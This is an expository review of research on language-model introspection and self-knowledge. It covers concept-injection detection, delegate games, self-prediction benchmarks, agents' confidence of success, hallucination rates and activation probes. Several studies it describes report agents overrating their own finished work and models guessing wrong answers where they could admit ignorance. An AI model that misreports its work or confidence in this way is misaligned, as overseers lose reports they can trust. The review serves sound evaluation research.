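### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of this machinery in open-weight models, whose activations anyone can examine. Much of the work used 500 concepts and Google's Gemma 3 27B. A set of "gate" features (patterns of activity with an identifiable role) normally pushes this model's answer towards no. An injection activates other features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates, so the model answers yes. The carriers respond more strongly to larger disturbances. Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on the same gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injection but misidentify the concept.

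The study also tested whether some vectors trigger detection only because they point in a direction that makes the model answer "yes". If a single direction controlled the answer, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger detection. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts and, for each pair, injected the difference between the two vectors and then its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, so a single direction cannot be the whole explanation.

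The ability to detect injected thoughts appears only after certain kinds of training. Gemma's base model, which has learned only to predict text, reported a thought in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials, so its answers did not distinguish the two. Among the versions of OLMo 3.1 32B published from each stage of its training, the first to distinguish injections from controls had undergone direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the preferred answers alone did not produce the ability, and reversing the pairs made the model worse than guessing. The training data was not about injected thoughts, and removing any one subject from it left the ability intact. The ability is therefore emergent in the strong sense that it came from training for something else.

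Detection rates also depend heavily on how readily a model reports a thought. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports a similar effect from prompting alone. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that a concept had been injected, even though its intermediate layers carried a clear signal of the injection. Adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. It also raised the information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts it had received from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, so the model still often got the concept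 wrong.

Nobody injects vectors into a working agent, so these results matter in practice only if models can use the same mechanism to report states that arise naturally. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. In models trained to report low-level signals from their own processing, the components that detect anomalies also helped to report signals that the model had generated itself. Whether this also happens in models without such training is an open question.

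### Introspection or a general alarm

In Lindsey's test, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated them by adding trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models often mistook these for trials with altered activations, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The models' reports apparently depended on whether something was unusual, whatever its source.

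Singh and colleagues point out that a very simple program could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size, without representing any state as its own. They therefore ask for evidence of second-order computation, in which the model represents its own representations, and think that behavioural tests alone cannot provide it. Their conditions are stricter than an engineer may need, since an alarm can be useful without identifying the problem. But an alarm that also responds to unusual text would be a poor way to detect problems inside the model.

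Later studies confirm that models detect injections much more reliably than they name them. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that process images and text. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of concept injections and only 9% of random-vector injections, but named the right concept in just 3.3% of trials. It mentioned the concept more often, in 8.7% of trials, when the researchers injected it without asking about thoughts. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), an injection can also make a model more likely to say yes in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in small models by asking questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. But Opus 4.1 and the six models in *Did I See It or Think It?* passed comparable checks.

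Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. The best candidates for the ability are proprietary models, which outsiders cannot run injection experiments on, so Shiller argues that the companies' own researchers now have to show that these models differ from open-weight ones. The published evidence is strongest for Opus 4 and 4.1, which often named the injected concept and gave no false alarms, but no independent group has been able to run Singh and colleagues' extra trials on them.

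### Tests that avoid self-report

Animals cannot say how confident they feel, so researchers let them skip difficult trials and see which ones they skip. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method into a "delegate game". Each model first takes a test to establish which questions it can answer. It then sees a record of how well a fictional teammate did on similar questions. Finally, it gets the original questions again and either answers each one or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. A model that can use an internal sense of confidence should delegate mainly the questions it got wrong in the first test.

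A model could also do well by recognising questions that are hard for everybody. Ackerman therefore controlled for subject, length, the share of unusual characters and, for some questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, the controls also included the model's own guess at how many educated people would know the answer. Ackerman measured the remaining link between a model's earlier success and its decisions as a partial correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many of the 17 models had a significant positive value, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest was 0.3. Even for the best model, earlier success accounted for only about 9% (0.3²) of the variation in decisions that the controls left unexplained.

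Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong. For some models, Ackerman could also use the probabilities they gave the answer options in the first test. How evenly a model spread these probabilities was a better predictor than correctness of whether it answered or delegated, with correlations of up to nearly 0.5. This suggests that the models have an internal confidence signal but make limited use of it. Habits from training also interfered. OpenAI's models, for example, tended to answer too many questions themselves, and some models rarely delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect.

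Ackerman's other test, the "second chance game", examines whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is shown a multiple-choice question from the first test and told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It has no record of that answer, so it has to work out what it would have said to avoid repeating it. Changing the wording of a prompt can change an answer, so Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the model was told that its earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Several recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, though the effect was modest.

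Some of them may have managed this without anticipating anything, for instance by choosing randomly. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the same experiments, checks for this. When GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it chose the option it had originally ranked second 73% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the three remaining options. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also spread their probability over fewer options than in the first test, which makes added randomness a less likely explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 spread theirs over more options, so randomness may explain their success.

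### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model what it would do and compare its answer with what it does. The best-known positive result comes from Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained one model to predict its own answers in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggested that it had information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal. According to Lindsey's summary, Song and colleagues later offered another explanation, that a model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones and is most similar to itself. After accounting for this similarity, they found no further advantage to self-prediction.

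Song and colleagues also tested models' self-knowledge about language, where one might expect it to be good. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so researchers can ask it whether a sentence is grammatical and compare its answer with its own probabilities. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The models may have known a good deal about grammar without having any special knowledge of their own grammatical judgements.

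Without special training, models predict their own behaviour poorly. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested 15 models on three tasks. In the first, a model had to predict which words it would list as associations with a given word. The best score was 63%, from OpenAI's o4-mini. In the second, it had to predict whether it would answer or refuse a request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. In the third, it had to rank four questions by how difficult they would be for it. Large models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and small ones about 60%. Models with extra reasoning ability averaged 68.3% on this task, against 68.7% for comparable models without it.

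Ezra and colleagues compare all these scores with a baseline of 50% for random guessing, which is too low for the association task. Most of the words presented did not appear in the models' lists, so a model that always said no would have scored above 50%. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, correct for this kind of problem by subtracting the score of a simple rule that ignores the specific example. For instance, if a change to the prompt alters a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, so a model that also scores 0.95 gets a skill score of zero.

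By this measure, recent models have some skill but make surprising mistakes. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved an arithmetic problem correctly, answering 623. When the researchers inserted a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. When asked separately, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its code for one task would use one of several built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate errors, so the cases do not show how common such errors are.

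Zeng and colleagues then trained three smaller open-weight models on synthetic questions about their own behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct predictions, made all three more skilled overall, and the improvement carried over in part to kinds of question they had not practised. Training them to imitate correct answers failed outside the practised formats. Even reinforcement learning did not consistently make a model better than other models at predicting its own behaviour. A Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one pair of models did show an advantage in self-prediction on one task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model learned as much from data about the other as the other learned from data about itself. Training can therefore make self-predictions more accurate,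 but most of the gain seems to come from learning how a model behaves, which an outside observer could learn too.

Some self-knowledge seems to share a cause with the behaviour it describes. Lindsey recounts an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes. The model could then report those weights without seeing its own choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looked for the source of such reports inside the network. In models that reported their preferences accurately, the preferences were in the same place as the apparent mechanism of self-report. The evidence so far covers simple preferences in one family of models, and the method can distinguish groups of models but cannot certify an individual model.

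### Reports that change with the prompt

A report on an internal state should stay the same as long as the state does. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (Konrad, ICML 2026) tests this for emotion-like states by keeping an intervention on the model's activations fixed while changing the worked examples in the prompt. In three open-weight models, examples from a different source shifted the reports towards that source's typical answers. The shift was smaller when the prompt explicitly tied the question to the current intervention.

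Konrad concludes that accuracy in one prompt environment is not enough to show that a model has an independent way of reporting its states. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues more generally that if models' descriptions of themselves change with the framing of the question, they cannot all be evidence about one thing. This matters for agents because their prompts keep changing as they work. A report that was accurate in a short test could become unreliable after fifty steps of tool output, even if the state it describes has not changed.

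Current models have trouble even with basic facts about themselves. In quick experiments reported in *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without a system prompt. They could name their family, such as Claude, but not their size class or version. Giving them web access and the ability to run tests on themselves barely changed their beliefs, and most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended. Chat services already address this by stating the model's identity in the system prompt, and for facts of this kind, such an explicit record works better than the models' emergent self-knowledge.

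### What a 20% detection rate is worth

Suppose an engineer looks for warning signs by asking an agent at every step whether anything unusual is happening inside it. Suppose also that something unusual happens in 100 of 10,000 steps, and that the rates from the injection experiments carry over to such natural events, which nobody has shown. With a 20% detection rate, the agent would report 20 of the 100 events and miss 80. When it reports nothing, the chance that something unusual is happening falls only from 1% to 0.8% (80 of 9,980 steps), so the lack of a report gives little reassurance.

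How much an alarm can be trusted depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, because normal steps far outnumber abnormal ones. The models Lindsey tested had no false alarms in 100 control trials, but a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also have none in 100 trials about 5% of the time. A 3% rate would produce about 297 false alarms over the 9,900 normal steps.

| Instrument | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
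|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, asked about injected thoughts | 20% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| The same, if the true false-alarm rate is 3% | 20% | 3% | 20 | 297 | 6% |
| Opus 4.1, asked if it is "experiencing anything unusual" | 42% | 20% | 42 | 1,980 | 2% |
| Gemma 3 27B without its refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 64 | 723 | 8% |

The third row uses results from another of Lindsey's prompts, which did not mention injection. Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. This vaguer question produced twice as many detections as the direct one, but its false alarms made it a far less useful test. The comparison slightly understates detection with the direct question, where a success also required naming the concept. The false-alarm rate thus depends on both the model and the question, and an engineer would have to measure it again after changing either.

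Asking repeatedly is of limited help because the same events would tend to go unnoticed each time. Lindsey found that some concepts went undetected even at strengths that were sufficient for others. Ten questions would detect 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of events only if each had an independent 20% chance of success. They would also raise at least one false alarm in 26% of normal steps, assuming a 3% false-alarm rate and independent errors.

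Livingstone treated its sensors as components that could fail. A harness could likewise treat a model's self-reports as readings with known error rates. Measuring those rates requires cases where the model's true state is known. Concept injection creates such cases artificially, but few of a model's internal states can be checked independently during ordinary work. A model's prediction of whether it will succeed at a task is easier to test, because the task eventually succeeds or fails.

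## Predicting success and recognising the limits of ability

Suppose the coding agent has another database to migrate. It could estimate its chance of success before it starts, judge afterwards whether the migration worked, and act on either judgement, for example by declining the job or running more tests. These are separate abilities, and either judgement is useless if the agent ignores it. When the agent judges finished work, it can inspect the changed files and any error messages, but when it estimates its chances beforehand, it has to rely on the task description and whatever the model has learned about itself.

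Research on predicting success goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* extends the idea to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", which covers a series of edits, commands and test runs. P(IS) is harder to estimate because small risks add up over many steps. If an agent has an independent 97% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it completes all of them only 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

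### Estimates before a coding task

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published three experiments on how confident models are of success before they attempt a task. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in a single attempt, warning that failure would have very bad consequences, and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

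All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and the ability to distinguish these tasks appeared to improve too. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. However, this ability started low in the Claude models, and most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

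### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In the second experiment, each model acted as a software contractor and received nine offers, one at a time. For each one, it stated its likelihood of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for an incorrect one. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the model's context, and the instructions included a note that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

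Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small changes for two models released later. Each series had nine contracts, and they used each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable contracts once, so half of all contracts were solvable. If a model accepts a fraction a of the solvable contracts and a fraction b of the others, its expected profit per contract is (a − b)/2 dollars. A model that accepts every contract therefore earns nothing on average, however well its estimates rank the tasks. A model that accepted 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others would earn $0.20 per contract, and one that knew exactly which contracts it could solve would earn $0.50.

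Models differed greatly in how they responded to failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had reduced its acceptance rate to about the ideal 50%, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and earned roughly nothing. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by declining more contracts, since their ability to rank the tasks improved only slightly. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success remained above 50%, even though it could see from its record that it had failed about half the time.

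The models' decisions were nevertheless consistent with their own numbers. Each model mostly accepted contracts above some stated probability p and declined those below it, with a cut-off that could depend on its profit so far, w. At the cut-off, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its valuation of money, u, satisfies

p·u(w + 1) + (1 − p)·u(w − 1) = u(w).

For example, if the cut-off is 0.7 when the model has earned nothing, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −0.7/0.3 = −2.33, so losing a dollar matters more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this way, though the instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about may explain some of their caution. The models kept to their cut-offs, which is better evidence of rationality than the increase of u with profit. Barkan and colleagues also cite that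 increase, but the equation guarantees it for any cut-off between 0 and 1. The models made poor decisions mainly because they overestimated their chances of success.

### Estimates during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better as they learn more about a task. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix an issue in a software project. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding.

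The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. At first, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, which made them better at telling those tasks from the ones they would fail. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they would fail, until they were worse at telling the two apart than at the first step. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at this as they progressed. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

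Confidence fell instead in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where a second agent built on the same model read each run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate of success fell from 0.58 to 0.37 and then to 0.17, below the true rate of 0.27. It fell about as much in runs that would succeed as in runs that would fail, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. The two studies used different models and tasks, and an agent reading another's unfinished work may be more critical than one continuing its own. For Claude models, at least, a late rise or fall in confidence was not a good guide to how a run would end.

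Agents also judge finished work too favourably. When agents in the same study reviewed completed patches (sets of code changes), GPT-5.2 Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of the patches succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, against a true rate of 22%. Instructing reviewers to look for problems sometimes helped. One reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct, but the fix failed. A reviewer given the instruction had noticed that a later step would still drop the new field, and estimated 25%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates almost equally for good and bad patches, so the model became no better at telling them apart.

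Some newer models also overestimate how well they have done. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then score their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. They often gave themselves about 80 even when the official score was much lower, and their self-ratings had little correlation with their performance.

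### Tests of 2026 models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured how confident models were of success before they attempted command-line tasks such as configuring systems and repairing software. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, with two 9-billion-parameter models. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers then measured its actual success rate over 32 attempts per task.

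| Model | Success on TBLite (100 tasks) | Overconfidence | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On TBLite, the models' average predictions varied much less than their success rates. Adding the two figures for each model gives average predictions of about 77% to 86%, while success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. Qwen3.5-9B's average prediction was higher than Tmax-9B's, although its success rate was lower.

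Overconfidence can be far greater on problems at the limit of a model's ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would resolve about 54 of them, but it resolved nine over the next three weeks. Its estimates had an average squared error of 0.351, higher than the 0.25 that would have resulted from giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

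| Stated probability | Conjectures | Resolved | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's estimates still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 24% of the conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher, against 7% of the rest. The estimates would therefore help a mathematician decide how to allocate computing time, though nine successes are too few to measure this benefit precisely. Khaitan and colleagues observed that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a complete proof. Letting the model choose the conjectures probably made it look more overconfident, because it would tend to choose problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

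Neither study included a Claude model, so they cannot show whether the improvement Barkan and colleagues saw in that family has continued. Opus 4.8's 20-point error in judging its finished work suggests that the problem remained.

### Knowing that a tool is needed, and using it

An agent also has to recognise when it can do a task itself and when it needs a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces KAPRO, a test that measures this judgement separately from the agent's behaviour. Of its 1,076 tasks, 310 need outside tools, for instance to fetch live data, and 398 need only the model's own abilities, such as translating a text. The other 368 are mixed. For example, if a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there, an agent should name Paris from memory and look up only the weather.

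In the "knowing" test, the model cannot act and has to list the tools that the task requires. In the "acting" test, it works freely while the researchers record the tools it uses. They score each set of tools, X, by its overlap with the correct set, T:

J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

An agent that uses the weather service and an unnecessary web search therefore scores 1/2. On a task that needs no tools, an agent scores 1 if it uses none and 0 if it uses any. A joint score is the harmonic mean of the average for knowing and the average for acting, so it is low if either is low. On mixed tasks, for example, GPT-5's averages of 86.0 and 36.6 out of 100 give a joint score of 51.3.

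That difference of 49 points was the largest among the 18 models tested. The table shows it with some other notable cases.

| Model | Tasks | Knowing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mixed | 86.0 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Tools needed | 98.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | No tools needed | 94.2 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | No tools needed | 44.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | No tools needed | 8.0 | 45.5 |

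On 74% of mixed tasks, GPT-5 named the right tools in one test but used the wrong set in the acting test. On tasks that needed no tools, Qwen3-235B Instruct usually said that some were needed, but often used none in the acting test. A model's statement about what it needs can thus be better or worse than its behaviour.

GPT-5 also helped create the tasks and the reference solutions, which may have raised its score for knowing. The scoring treats every unnecessary tool call as a mistake, even though checking a remembered fact can be sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning completed 96% of the no-tool tasks correctly despite its acting score of 14.5. Li and colleagues report that models with higher joint scores made fewer tool calls on these tasks, but this follows partly from the scoring rule.

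These results seem to conflict with those of Barkan and colleagues, whose models acted in line with their estimates. One likely reason is that their models wrote the estimate and the decision in the same short reply, so the decision could follow directly from the number. In KAPRO, the model gives its judgement in one session and acts in another, where nothing prompts it to consider whether it needs a tool. If this explanation is right, asking an agent for its judgement immediately before it acts should make its actions match that judgement more closely.

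### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that recognises that it can't answer a factual question can simply say "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models give a wrong answer instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that never refuses or gives a partial answer therefore has a rate of 100%, however much it knows.

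In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest guessing rates, at 4% and 11%. OpenAI's models guessed far more often. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier set of questions.

Higher accuracy does not by itself make a model guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 69% of the questions it did not answer correctly (22/32). Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a rate of 11% on the same measure, which implies about 59% correct answers and 5% wrong ones. Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but was much more likely to hold back when it would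 have been wrong.

Training may explain part of the difference. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages models, and the companies training them, to attempt every question. A high rate may therefore reflect a habit of answering as well as poor self-knowledge. The rate does not show whether a model has no internal sign of doubt or has one that does not affect its answer.

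### Information the model does not report

Probes can help make this distinction. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tried to predict from activations whether an agent's run had succeeded. They ran each of three open-weight coding models, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, on shell, database and Python tasks for up to ten turns. Automatic checks determined whether each run succeeded.

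Their main probe averages the last layer's activations from the end of each action over the whole run. It reduces the result to 64 numbers, which a logistic regression uses to output a probability of success. A second method measures how far and how steadily the activations move from step to step. The researchers compared both with methods that use only the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) it produced.

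| Method | AUROC across nine combinations of model and task type |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.45–0.70 |
| Changes in token probabilities over the run | 0.58–0.80 |
| Better of the two activation methods | 0.70–0.84 |

One of the activation methods had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations, beating the best token method by 0.03 to 0.14. This is good evidence that activations contain information about success that token probabilities don't. But the probes used activations from completed runs, which could reflect error messages and other feedback, so the results do not show that a model can predict failure in advance. Mammen and colleagues also did not ask the models how confident they were.

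In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) compared two predictors of success for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent in text-based household tasks, text games and a simulated shop. One was the agent's own estimate, stated at each step, of the probability that it would eventually succeed. The other was a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens. Before any special training, the agent's estimates had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, and the token measure predicted success better in all three settings.

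When a model's activations or token probabilities predict the outcome better than its statement does, people may say that the model holds information it does not report. Some difference is normal. The model computes its statement from its activations, so the statement cannot contain more information about the outcome than they do, and it usually contains less because it reduces thousands of numbers to one, such as "90%". The difference does not show that the model is concealing anything. The activations may contain only clues, such as an unfamiliar command or a recent error, which predict failure once a classifier has learned from many past runs how to weight them.

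Training can improve the statements themselves. Hathidara rewarded the agent for each step according to 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated probability of success and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is highest when c equals the true chance of success, so overstating or understating that chance lowers the expected reward. After training on recorded runs, the AUROC rose to between 0.68 and 0.85, and the statements predicted success better than the token measure.

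Much of this apparent foresight came from simpler cues. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or outperformed the trained agent in two of the three settings. With these cues removed, the agent's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. In an experiment with a live agent, Hathidara found that the trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to predict which attempts at the same task would succeed. This pattern is at least as consistent with the agent having learned which tasks tend to go badly as with it having learned to read its own current state.

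### Track records and reference classes

The probes and the trained agent both learned from recorded outcomes. A harness can use such outcomes more directly by counting an agent's successes and failures on each kind of task. MetaCogAgent, for example, stores the resulting estimates as capability profiles.

Suppose the harness starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n attempts, the estimated chance of success on the next attempt is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the coding agent has succeeded at 12 of 20 database tasks, this gives 13/22, or about 0.59. But if five of those tasks were migrations and only one of them succeeded, the estimate for migrations is 2/7, or about 0.29. If the agent must hand over any task with an estimated chance below 0.5, it would attempt the next migration using the first estimate but hand it over using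 the second. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to fail compared with asking for help.

Every task belongs to many classes, each with its own success rate, and the data alone do not determine which class to use. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the new task more closely but usually contains fewer cases. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.10 for all database tasks and 0.16 for migrations. If the one successful migration was the only one involving a small database, the estimate for migrations of small databases is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 0.67, based on a single case.

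A common compromise is to use the broader class to adjust the estimate for the narrower one. The agent succeeded at 11 of the 15 database tasks that were not migrations, a rate of 0.73. The harness could add five imaginary migrations with this success rate to the real ones, which gives (1 + 5 × 0.73)/(5 + 5) = 0.47. As real migrations accumulate, they outweigh the imaginary ones. Choosing the number five requires a judgement about how similar migrations are to other database work, but a harness with records for many kinds of task could instead estimate the number from how much their success rates differ.

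Counts reported by Suvarna and colleagues show that a model's success rate across a broad class of tasks can be misleading about individual tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 22% of its attempts overall, but in only 1 of 32 attempts at a task that involved registering a machine-learning model, and in none at a task that involved an authenticated network connection. Its own estimates were 18% for the first task and 88% for the second. GLM-5.2's estimate for the second task was also 88%, but it succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts. Suvarna and colleagues selected these tasks as illustrations, but the results still show that the same estimate can be nearly right for one model and far too high for another. Keeping a separate record for each model would reveal the difference.

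A harness can use the record to set the overall level of confidence and the model's estimates to distinguish one task from another. In the contract experiment, a simple count would soon have shown that only about half the contracts were solvable, but it would have given every contract the same probability of success. The models ranked contracts better than chance but overestimated how often they would succeed. By recording these estimates alongside the outcomes, a harness can learn a correction. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* reports that, for GPT-5.2 Codex's reviews of finished patches, such a correction reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates to 0.01. The gap was 0.42 in the original reviews and 0.30 when the reviewers had to look for bugs. The correction left the AUROC at 0.58, so the reviews remained a poor way to choose which patches a person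 should check.

A correction of this kind may not hold for tasks or models other than those that produced the record. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model resolved 3 of the 17 conjectures it rated between 0.70 and 0.79. Applying that rate to routine programming would greatly underestimate the same model's ability. Similarly, a model's failures may not be relevant to its next version. The estimate can also become outdated. If the harness stops giving the agent migrations after one success in five, it collects no further evidence about them, and the estimate stays at 0.29 even if the agent has since become able to do the work.

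## Keeping track of progress, tools and surroundings

An agent's ability, such as its success rate at database migrations, changes slowly. The coding agent's next attempt will move its estimated chance of success only from 2/7 to 3/8 or 2/8, so a harness loses little by updating the estimate once a day. But the agent's condition can change with every command, so even a second-old record of it can be out of date. This condition includes the work already done, the resources left, the tools that currently respond and the surroundings, such as whether the agent is connected to a test copy of the database or the live one.

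### Where a model gets its information

Training fixes a model's weights before a task begins, so the model can learn its current state only from its context. When that state changes, the model cannot take the change into account until something adds it to the context.

Suppose the coding agent has moved 12 of 22 tables when a colleague moves six more by hand. The model's information stays the same until the agent runs a command that lists the tables or the harness adds a notice. Before then, the agent may plan to move ten tables when only four remain. The monitor in a MAPE-K loop would have checked the database on a schedule, but a language-model agent checks it only when the model requests a check or somebody has programmed the harness to run one.

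Old information also stays in the context. After the agent lists the tables again, the context contains two lists, one showing 12 finished tables and the other 18, and the model has to work out which is current. A harness can help by timestamping each reading or removing readings that newer ones replace.

### How much room is left

A model's context window holds a limited number of tokens. The model can't simply read off how many remain, because the text usually doesn't include a count of the tokens used, and the maximum is a setting of the service. In *context-awareness*, a developer who publishes as hesreallyhim reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows users, but not the model, how full the context is, and that the model, when asked, mostly guesses from the length of the conversation. The developer's plugin adds the percentage to the model's context, along with the rate of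 use and an estimate of how many tool calls remain. This is one person's account, without measurements of how far off the guesses were.

An agent can plan badly if it misjudges how much of its context window it has used. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the agent has used 150,000, and each table takes about 6,000. Ten tables remain, but only eight will fit. If the agent estimates that the window is half full, it will calculate that 16 fit and start on all ten. With the correct figure, it can save a list of finished tables before the space runs out.

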